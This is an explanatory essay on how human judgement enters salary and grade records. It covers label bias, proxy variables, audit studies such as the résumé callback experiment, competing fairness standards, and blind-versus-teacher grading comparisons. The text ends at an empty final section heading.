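# Can a Dataset of Human Decisions Be Free of Bias? Salary and Grade Records as Examples

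## How human judgement gets into salary and grade records

Machine learning builds software from examples. A developer gathers past cases with their answers, and a program searches for the pattern that best connects the facts of each case to its answer. The resulting model then supplies answers for new cases. Payroll files and school mark books are attractive sources of examples because they are long and already in numbers. But a person decided every answer in them. A salary of 52,000 or a grade of B+ summarizes several people's opinions, and a model that learns from these records may also learn whatever was unfair in the opinions. In an early statement of this concern, Barocas and Selbst (2014) wrote in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that imperfect data can allow algorithms to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers".

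### A salary, step by step

Before a manufacturer meets any candidates for a purchasing analyst job, someone at the firm has decided the job's level, meaning how complex the work is, how much the analyst may decide alone, and how much of the business depends on her. Bayer and Kuhn (2026), in *Job levels and Wages*, give the example of a baker who develops new recipes and so works at a higher level than one who only follows them, though both have the same occupation. In the German earnings surveys they used, from 2006 to 2018, job level alone accounts for 47 percent of the variation in wages.

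At a larger employer, a committee may decide a job's level. The *EU-wide guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation and classification* (2026), from the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an agency of the European Union, propose that two to five people score each job on skills, responsibility, effort and working conditions, and then put jobs of equal value in the same pay grade. The committee rates the job without considering who holds it, which prevents some favouritism. However, EIGE's *Understand gender bias* warns that bias in how an organisation defines or applies the criteria can still leave jobs dominated by women in lower grades than men's jobs of similar complexity, responsibility or effort.

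Next a recruiter picks an opening salary offer, often after the applicant has named a figure. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and found that 78 percent of their workers hold positions where individual bargaining is possible. Almost all the firms ask applicants what they expect to earn, and about a third insist on an answer. The typical firm can adjust pay by 3 percent for people entering the labour market, 7 percent for experienced staff and 13 percent for managers. In the survey, 44 percent of firms said that differences in first offers affect final pay at least as much as the negotiation that follows.

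The same researchers also surveyed workers and compared men and women in the same occupation at the same workplace. They found a gender pay gap of 4 to 5 percentage points where pay was individually negotiated and no gap where it was not. Workers were not randomly assigned to negotiate, so the comparison cannot prove that negotiation caused the whole gap. It does suggest that a salary negotiated by an applicant and a recruiter deserves a closer look than one set by a fixed scale.

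Each year after that, a supervisor rates the analyst's work and somebody decides her raise. *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (Castilla, 2008) studied a large American service company where different people made those two judgements at different times. Among employees in the same job and work unit, women and minorities had neither lower starting salaries nor lower ratings than white men. But they received smaller raises than white men with the same ratings and supervisor, a difference that a check of the ratings alone would have missed.

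Small differences in raises add up. Ten raises of 3 percent take a salary of 50,000 to about 67,200, and ten raises of 2.5 percent take it to about 64,000. Payroll then holds only the analyst's current salary, and nobody can tell from it how much came from the committee, the recruiter, her own opening request or the managers who decided her raises over the decade.

### A course grade, step by step

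Human judgement enters grades in a similar way. In a hypothetical history course, the lecturer decides that an essay will count for 50 percent of the grade, a written exam for 40 and class participation for 10. That choice is already a judgement about what it means to know history, and it suits some students better than others. A teaching assistant gives one student's essay 78, and the lecturer gives her exam 82. The seminar leader, working from memory at the end of term, gives her 75 for participation. Her total is 79.3, and an A− begins at 80. The department lets lecturers raise the grade of a student who is within one mark of the boundary, but this lecturer decides not to, and the registrar enters a B+.

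If the seminar leader had interpreted the student's quietness as attention instead of boredom and given a mark of 85, the total would have been 80.3 and the recorded grade would have been an A−. The transcript shows neither the participation mark nor the decision about rounding.

Developers have already used such judgements as training examples. In a 2012 competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, entrants wrote programs to match the scores human graders give to student essays. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that a student's choice of words signals social background and that some graders are prejudiced on that basis. A program that matches their scores may preserve the prejudice.

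### What the numbers stand for

A label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict, which here is the salary or the grade. A feature is any other recorded fact about a person that the model may use to predict the label, such as years of experience. The same column can be either. For example, past salary is a label for a model that suggests pay and a feature for a model that ranks job applicants.

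A label usually represents something nobody can observe directly, such as mastery of a subject or the value of someone's work. Social scientists call this a construct. A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of one that wasn't recorded, as when a researcher uses income to represent a person's whole social and economic position. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years. Such a tool rates people as worse employees if earlier employers underpaid them, and so reinforces existing pay gaps by gender and race.

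Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the general problem with a simpler quantity, height:

recorded height = true height + error

When height is measured with an accurate ruler, the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, and averaging more profiles will not remove that difference. Errors in a label cause label bias when they are systematically larger for one group than for another, or run in a different direction. The equation also applies to mastery of history, but there is no instrument to measure the true value.

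The relevant groups here are protected groups, which are defined by characteristics that discrimination law covers, such as sex or race. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) adds that checking one characteristic at a time can miss unfairness to groups defined by a combination of characteristics. An employer might treat Black women badly while its figures for women overall and for Black employees overall look acceptable.

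### Two senses of bias

In statistics, bias means systematic error, while in ordinary speech it means unfair treatment. Mitchell and colleagues apply both senses to data. They use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, caused by an unrepresentative sample or faulty measurement. Data have "societal bias" when they record objectionable social arrangements, even if they do so accurately. For example, arrests are a flawed measure of crime where the police treat groups differently, but even a perfect count of crimes would reflect an unequal society, including in what the law defines as a crime.

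*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term "historical bias" for harm that arises even from perfectly measured data. Women held 5 percent of chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned one woman in twenty results would have matched that figure, but this doesn't settle whether the results should match it.

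A grade can go wrong in either sense. If a marker takes five marks off an essay because of the student's dialect, the grade understates what she knows, and a fairer marker could correct it. If she knows less because her school had no history teacher, the grade may be accurate, and marking the essay again would not change it.

A payroll file records what the firm paid about as accurately as data about people can. It becomes a faulty measure when someone uses it to represent what the work was worth.

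### The inheritance argument

The argument that a model will take over the unfairness of its training records has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past decisions about pay or grades were partly unfair to some group.
2. The labels record those decisions.
3. Training rewards a model for reproducing the labels.
4. So the model reproduces the unfairness.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition. A standard method for predicting a number adjusts the model to make the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels as small as possible. The best prediction for people with the same features is then their average label. If managers underpaid women by 4,000 and gender is among the features, the predictions for women will be 4,000 too low. Training works this way unless a developer deliberately chooses a different objective.

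Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about a particular file, and either may be false. Premise 1 also assumes a standard of fairness, and people disagree about what that standard should be. At the company Castilla studied, there was good evidence of unequal treatment in the raises but none in the ratings. Premise 2 is false if the developer finds a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

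The conclusion also requires a condition that the list leaves out, which is that the unfairness must follow a pattern the features reveal. Mitchell and colleagues make this qualification when they write that models reproduce unfair patterns "to the extent that they are predictive". Suppose a marker is harsher on Mondays. This is unfair to the students whose essays are marked that day, but if the file has no dates and the harshness affects all sorts of students alike, the model can't link it to any feature, and it averages out as noise over many essays. A model can learn prejudice against a group, however, because group membership is correlated with many parts of a person's record.

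Adding more records does not remove bias that comes from human judgement. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She adds pictures of women, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and seldom predicts that women are suitable. He adds data on more women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had too few examples of women, but the colleague's model had learned the raters' opinion of women, which the added ratings repeated.

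### Why deleting the group column is not enough

One response is to remove gender from the file before training. In an invented firm, 100 men and 100 women do equally valuable work, but managers pay each man 50,000 and each woman 46,000. The developer deletes the gender column, which leaves one feature, whether the person has ever worked part-time. The answer is yes for 90 of the women and 10 of the men.

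The model now predicts the average salary for each answer. Among the 100 people with a "yes", 90 earn 46,000 and 10 earn 50,000, so the prediction is 46,400. For a "no" it is 49,600. The average prediction is 46,720 for women and 49,280 for men. The gap was 4,000 and is now 2,560, so 64 percent of it remains after the deletion. The model also disadvantages the ten men who once worked part-time, predicting 3,600 less than the firm paid them.

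The arithmetic follows a general rule, so long as the shortfall is the same for every woman:

predicted salary = average fair salary for people with these features − shortfall × share of women among them

With the gender column, that share is either 0 or 1, and the predictions for women include the full shortfall. Without it, the result depends on how well the other features predict gender. If 60 women and 40 men had worked part-time, only 4 percent of the gap would have remained. But real files hold dozens of features, which together can identify a group far better than any one of them alone. Google PAIR's 2020 interactive explainer *Hidden Bias* shows this with simulated college grades. In the simulation, a sexist college culture had lowered women's marks, and a model with enough detail about each student could still score women poorly without their gender.

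Deleting the features that reveal a trait such as gender as well can remove useful information. The textbook's *Introduction* gives the example of a model that scores résumés for a programming job. The age at which people start programming is correlated with gender, but how long someone has programmed also helps predict how well they will do the work.

Sometimes the deleted column would have helped the model. In another of Google PAIR's simulations, an interviewer underrates applicants from poor families, but the college grades that the model has to predict do not depend on family income. A model that has each applicant's family income can correct for the interviewer's bias. Here a feature (the interviewer's rating) is biased and the label is not, which is the reverse of the example with the underpaid women.

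### Testing decisions with paired files

Premise 1 is hard to establish from the records alone. An employer sees more of an applicant than any dataset contains, so a gap between two groups may reflect something the employer saw and the researcher did not. In a paired test, the researcher avoids this problem by sending decision-makers files that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as the name, and comparing the decisions.

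*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) reports the best-known version of this experiment. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to choose names that were far more common among white babies than African American babies, or the reverse, and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one randomly chosen résumé in each pair carried an African American name. The résumés sent to a single employer differed from one another, but across the experiment the same résumé went out under both kinds of name.

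Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with African American-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can explain the difference.

They also found that a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names and by 0.51 points for African American names, the latter too small a change to distinguish from chance. A model trained on those callbacks could learn both to apply a flat penalty to Black applicants and to give their qualifications less weight.

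Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged the experiment's limits. They measured callbacks, which are neither job offers nor wages. Names suggest race without stating it, and some employers may not have noticed them. Newspaper advertisements are only one route to a job. The experiment also doesn't prove that any one employer discriminated, since nobody received a call for 83 percent of the advertisements. It does establish that these employers' decisions, taken together, depended on the name, which is the kind of fact premise 1 requires.

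### Decisions, counts and instrument readings

The argument that data inherit human bias applies only to records of decisions. It doesn't support the stronger claim that every dataset contains human bias, because many columns hold counts or instrument readings.

Counts still depend on how people behave. A sales manager might replace performance reviews with the number of sales closed, but the *Introduction* notes that customers may respond better to some salespeople than others, and that a workplace may be hostile to some of its staff. A clerk can record with perfect accuracy whether a defendant turned up in court, but that doesn't settle whether the court should treat someone who could not get time off work like someone who fled.

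Instruments reflect choices made by the people who make and use them. For a long time, camera manufacturers set colour balance to suit lighter skin. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' smartphones to detect potholes. Because more people own smartphones in wealthier districts, the reports reflected who owned a phone as well as where the road was broken. The resulting map would be skewed even if the sensors registered every jolt correctly.

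Other measurements give much less reason to suspect bias. When a good ruler is used to measure height, its errors don't depend on the person's sex. A card reader on a lecture-room door logs every student by the same rule, and human judgement enters when a teacher decides to count attendance towards the grade.

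## Deciding what an unbiased record would look like

Calling a mark of 62 biased suggests that a different mark would have been right, or at least fairer. A developer therefore has to decide what to compare a mark book or payroll file with before she can test it for bias. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard and points out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. It cites American figures in which women held 7.8 percent of aerospace engineering jobs and 97 percent of speech and language pathology jobs. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, but whether either deviation is unjust depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on what kept women out of one profession and men out of the other.

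In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar definition, that an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this covers too much. A basketball referee might misunderstand one rule and always penalise the attacker when the defender is at fault. He departs from the rules systematically, but he does so for both teams, so the reviewer would call him incompetent, not biased. Kelly's answer to such cases is that he wants to capture what is important in the idea of bias, even if his definition differs from ordinary usage at the margins. The dispute matters little for grades. A lecturer who marks every essay five points too low resembles the referee, and her marks have no label bias because she treats every group alike.

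### Five possible standards

Suppose a school's teachers gave group A's essays an average mark of 72 and group B's an average of 62. Other teachers then marked the same essays blind, meaning without knowing who wrote them.

| Average mark | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the students' own teachers | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| From blind markers | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Own teachers minus blind markers | +2 | −4 | 6 |

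The least demanding standard is that the record accurately reports what happened. By this standard, a grade record has no bias if teachers awarded the marks in it and the registrar copied them correctly. This standard catches typing errors and missing overtime payments, and it is enough for some purposes. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, discuss software that warns a university which students may need help. They don't believe that grading is unbiased, but if a master's programme admits students by their final average, calculated from the grades on file, those grades are the right ones for predicting who will qualify. The standard is not enough when somebody uses the marks to represent what students know, because an accurately copied mark meets it even if the teacher who gave the mark was prejudiced.

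A developer who cares about what students know could instead require the marks to measure mastery of the subject (the construct) equally accurately for every group. If the blind marks are correct, the teachers overrated group A by 2 points and underrated group B by 4, so the bias is 2 − (−4) = 6 points. The other 4 points of the gap count as a real difference in mastery. For salaries, the construct would be the value of the work, and equal-pay laws give criteria for it, such as skill and responsibility.

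Equal accuracy requires a reference standard, meaning a measurement that people treat as correct. Blind marks could serve as one, but they may be biased too. If the blind markers also underrate group B by 1 point relative to group A, perhaps because they dislike its dialect, then the real bias is 7 points. Equal accuracy also doesn't account for how a difference in mastery came about, so a record can satisfy it even when one group knows less because its schools were worse.

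A developer who has only the teachers' marks could require equal averages for the two groups, which makes the bias 72 − 62 = 10. This needs no reference standard, but it assumes that the groups know equal amounts. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give physical strength as a case where this kind of assumption fails, because a model that had to predict equal strength for men and women could be too inaccurate to use. Equal averages also don't guarantee fairness. A teacher could give group B random marks that average 72 without reading an essay, which would be unfair to the best students in the group.

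There is still a moral case for ignoring real differences. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. On that view, a student shouldn't lose a college place because her parents couldn't pay for test preparation. This is a reason to distribute places differently, but it doesn't make her test score an inaccurate measure of what she can do today, and a lecturer planning a remedial class would want to know the score.

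Courts often ask whether a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group and nothing else had changed. A paired test measures this directly, but the averages in the table can't show it. If the teachers react to group membership itself, putting group A names on group B's essays would raise group B's average from 62 to 68, a bias of 6 points. But if the teachers mark down quiet students, and group B has more of them, changing the names would have no effect. The bias would then be 0 by this standard, although blind marking would still reveal the 6-point difference.

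The phrase "nothing else had changed" is also unclear. If a woman had been a man from birth, she might have attended different classes and had a different career. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the name on the page, but it examines only the last decision in a long series. A decision-maker can also pass the test by treating everybody equally badly. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece recalls a football player who said his coach treated all the players the same, like dogs.

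### The decision a fair process would have made

The most ambitious standard is the decision that each person deserved. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, call it the "desert decision", from the philosophers' noun for what somebody deserves. It depends on a person's actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody records it, but they show that a statistician can estimate how often people deserved a favourable decision if three assumptions hold:

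1. Among people with the same relevant qualifications, the deserved decision doesn't depend on group membership.
2. Unfairness runs in one direction. Decision-makers may refuse deserving members of the disadvantaged group or accept undeserving members of the advantaged group, but they never do the reverse.
3. The file contains a further fact that helps predict who deserves acceptance but has no effect on how often decision-makers treat people unfairly.

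For example, at an invented college, Group A is the advantaged group, and the further fact is whether an applicant scored high or low on an entrance test.

| Share admitted | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 64% | 37% |
| Group B | 48% | 24% |

Under the second assumption, everyone the college admitted from group B deserved a place, but so did some of the applicants it turned away. Under the third, the college turned away the same fraction of deserving applicants at both score levels. Since 48 is twice 24, deserving applicants must be twice as common among high scorers as among low scorers.

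In group A, everyone the college refused deserved refusal. It refused 36 percent of high scorers and 63 percent of low scorers, so undeserving applicants must be four-sevenths as common among high scorers as among low scorers. By the first assumption, the share of applicants at each score level who deserved a place is the same in both groups. The only shares that fit are 60 percent of high scorers and 30 percent of low scorers. The college therefore rejected a fifth of group B's deserving applicants and admitted a tenth of group A's undeserving ones.

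Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, with résumé quality as the further fact. They estimated that 1.6 percent of employers' decisions differed from the deserved one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 percent. This total adds little to the original experiment, which had already found a 3.2-point gap in callbacks. Half the résumés carried each kind of name, and the first two assumptions attribute the whole gap to undeserved decisions, so the total has to be about half the gap.

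The method adds estimates for particular groups of applicants. In one cluster of roughly 100 to 200 applicants, nearly all seeking jobs as sales representatives, the estimated chance that an employer would ignore a deserving applicant with a Black-sounding name was around 60 percent.

That detail depends on the third assumption, which is open to doubt here. Zhang and colleagues argue that the researchers' label of "high" or "low" quality could not have affected how unfairly employers acted, because employers never saw it. But if the label predicts who deserved a call, it presumably reflects details of the résumé that the other columns miss. Employers could read those details, and they may have given them less weight under a Black-sounding name.

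Data can sometimes show that the assumptions are false. If the college had admitted more high scorers from group B than from group A, at least one assumption would have to be false. But passing such checks does not prove the assumptions true. In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues violated the second assumption by reversing a tenth of the decisions it covers, and their 95 percent confidence intervals then contained the true amount of unfairness only about 84 or 85 percent of the time.

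The first assumption also does little to establish what anyone deserves. A coin flip would satisfy it, as they acknowledge. The published method handles only yes-or-no decisions, so it can't yet quantify the gap between 72 and 62.

An unbiased process can still produce a biased outcome, according to a Public Discourse (2023) review of Kelly's book. The review gives the example of a randomly generated description of a scholar's work that happens to exaggerate its importance. An honest blind marker can likewise overrate an essay by chance.

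### What the recorded marks cannot settle

Choosing between equal accuracy and no difference requires a belief about something the file doesn't contain. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalizes this with three "spaces", each a set of people or outcomes with a distance between each pair.

- The construct space places people by the qualities that ought to matter for the decision, such as mastery or determination.
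- The observed space places the same people by what somebody recorded about them, such as marks or answers to a questionnaire.
- The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission and refusal.

A decision is fair, on their definition, if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar outcomes. In symbols, for two small numbers ε and ε′ and any two people x and y:

if distance(x, y) ≤ ε in the construct space, then distance(outcome of x, outcome of y) ≤ ε′

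An algorithm works only from the observed space, and the mapping from the construct space to the observed space may have shifted whole groups. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias when the mapping distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. For example, marks have structural bias if groups A and B know equal amounts but their average marks differ by 10 points, even if the order within each group is preserved.

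They then describe two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", distances between records closely match distances in the construct space. Under "we're all equal", every group has nearly the same distribution of the construct. People can also adopt the second worldview if they think the groups do differ, but for reasons outside anyone's control that the decision should disregard.

If the records are nearly accurate, a rule that treats similar records similarly is fair enough. For example, if marks misstate the real difference between any two students by at most 2 points, and a scoring rule adds at most 1 point of distortion, the scores misstate that difference by at most 3 points. If instead all groups are equal, a rule that gives every group the same spread of outcomes avoids discriminating between them. But equalising outcomes is unfair to better-qualified people if the records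 are accurate, and treating similar records alike passes on the bias if they are not.

The "impossibility" in the paper's title is that no rule can guarantee fairness when there is structural bias. Friedler and colleagues argue for this informally, with a counterexample. To see why it holds, suppose group A's mastery averages 72 and group B's averages 62 at one school, while both groups average 67 at another, where biased marking makes the two schools' mark books identical. Any rule based only on the mark book will make the same decisions at both schools, so it can't be fair at both.

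This proves that the file alone can't guarantee that it is free of bias, but not that every dataset has structural bias or that every decision based on biased data is unfair. A second set of marks could still help distinguish the two schools.

Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, and they add a range of positions between them. A number, α, gives the share of the recorded gap that reflects a real difference in the construct, from 0 if all groups are equal to 1 if what you see is what you get. In the school example, the blind marks suggest that 4 of the 10 points are real, so α is 0.4. Dunkelau and Duong say that the value of α has to come from social research and public debate.

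Binns argues that rules about similar individuals and rules about groups do not conflict in principle. A college can apply "treat like cases alike" only after deciding which cases are alike. Suppose it concludes that adversity lowers a disadvantaged group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It can then count a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from another. A rule about similar individuals would be based on the same belief as a rule about groups, but the college would still have to justify the 100 points.

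Friedler and colleagues also prove a result about cut-offs that gives a reason to doubt their definition of fairness. If outcomes come in separate steps, two nearly identical students can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, even when the measurement is almost perfect. Under their definition, every pass mark would then be unfair, including one that teachers apply consistently to all groups. Most people would call it bad luck, rather than bias, when a student just misses the mark.

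### Checking whether a grade measures mastery

A developer who chooses equal accuracy needs evidence that a mark measures mastery at all. Jacobs and Wallach recommend eight checks. One is for reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and the other seven are for validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. The examples below apply these checks to a history grade.

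| Check | Question about the grade | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Would the same essay get a similar mark next month? | A 78 becomes a 65 |
| Face validity | Do the marks look plausible? | The class's best historian fails |
| Content validity | Does the grade cover mastery of history and nothing else? | Talking in seminars earns a tenth of it |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Top students do badly in a well-tested external exam |
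| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something unrelated? | Neat handwriting raises marks |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | It is no guide to results in the next history course |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers believe about learning? | A year of teaching makes no difference |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Students avoid hard courses to protect their averages |

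Reliability is the easiest to test, and testing it can expose a nearly worthless measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, based on his students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a reliable mark can still be biased, for example if the marker always takes off five points for dialect.

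Content validity is harder because people disagree about the construct. One historian may think mastery means knowing what happened, while another may think it means weighing sources. Jacobs and Wallach call such ideas "essentially contested" and ask developers to state which understanding they are using. The developer can then ask whether the grade includes the right components and combines them sensibly.

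Jacobs and Wallach warn that a measure's agreement with other measures (convergent validity) means little if those measures are poorly tested themselves, since they may share the same flaw. For example, a prejudiced teacher's marks will agree with those of a colleague who has the same prejudice.

To learn about label bias, a developer has to run the checks for each group separately. Grades might predict results in the next course well overall, even if students from group B regularly do better there than their grades predicted. That would be evidence that their first grades were too low, unless the second lecturer favoured the group. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that has to be argued for, so the checks can give good reasons to trust blind marks more than the teachers' own marks, but they can't prove that either set is valid.

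### How physicists managed without a true temperature

Physicists once had to improve thermometers without knowing the correct temperatures to check them against, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Lecture notes on the book from NYU include readings from three thermometers with different liquids. All three agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers set those two points, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

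Each scale is based on the assumption that its liquid expands evenly as it warms. To test this assumption for mercury, an experimenter would have to compare mercury's expansion with the true temperature, which she could measure only with a thermometer she already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws of nature").

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by using a less demanding test, which Chang calls comparability. A single situation has only one true temperature, so thermometers of a good type should agree with one another. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals. That didn't prove it correct, because varying another detail of the instruments might still have revealed a disagreement, and physicists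 had to judge when the agreement was good enough to work with. Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

A school can similarly give each essay to several blind markers, have some essays typed and others handwritten, choose markers from different backgrounds, and drop any procedure whose results change with things that shouldn't matter. It can do all this without knowing any student's true mastery of history.

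Chang's history also shows how agreement can mislead. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, whose results were close to one another. According to the NYU notes, Chang concludes that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement. Blind markers who trained together may likewise agree without being right. Their agreement is persuasive only to the extent that they are independent, although any disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong.

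The comparison with physics also has a limit. Better thermometers helped physicists settle what temperature was, partly because they could connect temperature to other laws about heat. Once a department has agreed what historical knowledge is, better marking can reduce error in measuring it, but better marking can't settle whether the department should value facts or argument.

### Is every dataset biased?

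The claim that every dataset contains human bias is hardest to defend for counts and sensor readings, but there are good arguments that even these contain it.

Even a measurement that seems purely physical involves assumptions about what matters. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether a person's height should include hair or shoes. Standing height is a sensible measure for many purposes, but a designer who uses it to set the height of a kitchen worktop may make the kitchen unusable for someone in a wheelchair, even if the measurements are perfectly accurate.

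A correct total can also be a poor measure of what someone needs to know. Jacobs and Wallach describe Human Rights Watch's report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received in each one-month period. A worker paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could seem to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The system added real deposits correctly but misstated the monthly earnings of people whose paydays didn't line up with its calendar.

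Sensor data have the same weakness. In Danks and London's example, engineers train a self-driving car on recordings from Pittsburgh. The recordings may represent driving in Pittsburgh faithfully, but they are biased as a sample of driving across the United States because they reflect local customs, which the car would learn. The best argument for the universal claim generalises from such cases and holds that any dataset is biased for some possible use.

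If two groups really differ in mastery, no set of marks can both measure them equally accurately and show no difference between them. If marks of 70 and 66 accurately reflect the two groups' mastery, removing the 4-point gap would make the marks less accurate for at least one group. Danks and London describe cases where a developer might deliberately choose statistically biased data to make a system morally unbiased. For example, data that misrepresent the present population might keep a system for allocating healthcare from preserving an unjust status quo.

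One can accept all these examples and still reject the universal claim. Even if every dataset is biased for some use, a particular dataset may not be biased for the use at hand. The Pittsburgh recordings may be fine for a car that never leaves Pittsburgh, and the list of deposits is fine for a bank statement. Similarly, although no marks can meet every standard, they may still meet the one a developer has good reason to choose.

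Not every human choice is a bias. Somebody decided to measure height without shoes, but that decision favours nobody unless the data is used for something where shoes matter more for one group than another. If choosing what to measure were enough to make data biased, we could no longer use the word to distinguish a prejudiced teacher's mark book from a log of outdoor temperatures.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a harmless deviation counts as bias. Kelly allows a neutral sense of the word, as in "a biased coin", but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one. If Berker is right, the Pittsburgh recordings are merely unrepresentative until someone uses them in a way open to criticism, and the universal claim loses many of its examples.

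A defender of the claim can reply that these exceptions cover few real uses, because developers seldom want a model that only reproduces a count. They want to know who is diligent or who will do well in a job. The count then becomes a proxy for diligence or future performance, and its error can differ between groups. Even in a narrow use, the error will rarely be exactly equal across groups. For example, a height rod is a little less accurate for people who can't stand up straight.

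The second part of this reply is weaker than the first. If the average error differs between two groups by a tenth of a millimetre, the measurement is biased in a strict sense, but the difference is too small to affect how well a door frame or school uniform fits anyone. The first part applies even to the card reader on the lecture-room door. Its log can be an unbiased record of whose card opened the door and still understate the diligence of students who work during the day and study at night.

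## Testing grade records against anonymous marking

In the invented school, comparing the gap in the teachers' marks with the gap in the blind marks revealed 6 points of bias. Economists make the same comparison with real grades, usually taking the blind mark from a national test that outside examiners score. Andersland (2017), in *The Extent of Bias in Grading*, traces the method to Victor Lavy's 2008 study of gender bias in Israeli schools.

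### The difference-in-differences equation

*Gender Differences in Teacher Grading Across School Subjects* (Otten, 2026) used this method on German ninth-graders, who are 14 or 15 years old. Each student had a January grade from their own teacher and a score from a national test in the same subject that spring. The people who scored the tests knew nothing about the students or their schools. The scores didn't count towards grades, and teachers never saw individual students' results. The samples range from 31,590 students in biology to 49,548 in German.

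Grades and test scores use different scales, so Otten converted both to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On the converted scale an average student has a score of 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, a student with a score of 1 has done better than about five in six others. He then fitted this equation separately for each subject:

score = α + β × girl + γ × teacher + δ × (girl × teacher) + error

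Every student appears in the data twice, once with the blind test score and once with the teacher's grade. "Girl" is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, and "teacher" is 1 for a teacher's grade and 0 for a blind score. Filling in the ones and zeros gives four averages:

| | Boys | Girls | Girls' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | α | α + β | β |
| Teachers' grades | α + γ | α + β + γ + δ | β + δ |

The grading term, δ, is the girls' lead in teachers' grades minus their lead on the blind test. Each lead is itself a difference, so the method is called difference-in-differences.

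In maths, boys lead by 0.162 SD on the blind test (β = −0.162). The grading term favours girls by 0.238 SD, so girls lead by −0.162 + 0.238 = 0.076 SD in teachers' grades. The grading term equals about a quarter of a grade on Germany's six-point scale.

The value of γ in maths is −0.120, but this doesn't show that teachers mark boys down, because Otten set the average of both measures to zero. If girls' average is higher in grades than on the test, boys' average has to be lower. Girls' average rises by −0.120 + 0.238 = 0.118, almost as much as boys' falls. The equation can show that grades favour girls relative to boys, but not whether teachers are generous to girls or harsh to boys.

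The grading term favours girls in all six subjects:

| Subject | Girls' lead on the blind test (SD) | Grading term (SD) | Girls' lead in teachers' grades (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.229 | 0.268 | 0.497 |
| Maths | −0.162 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
| English | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.316 |
| Chemistry | 0.038 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Physics | −0.021 | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| Biology | 0.196 | 0.073 | 0.269 |

The term is nearly as large in maths as in German, so a stereotype that girls are good with language might explain the German result but not the maths one. In every subject, the term is also larger at the Gymnasium, the academic type of secondary school, than at other schools.

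### Bias, or credit for effort?

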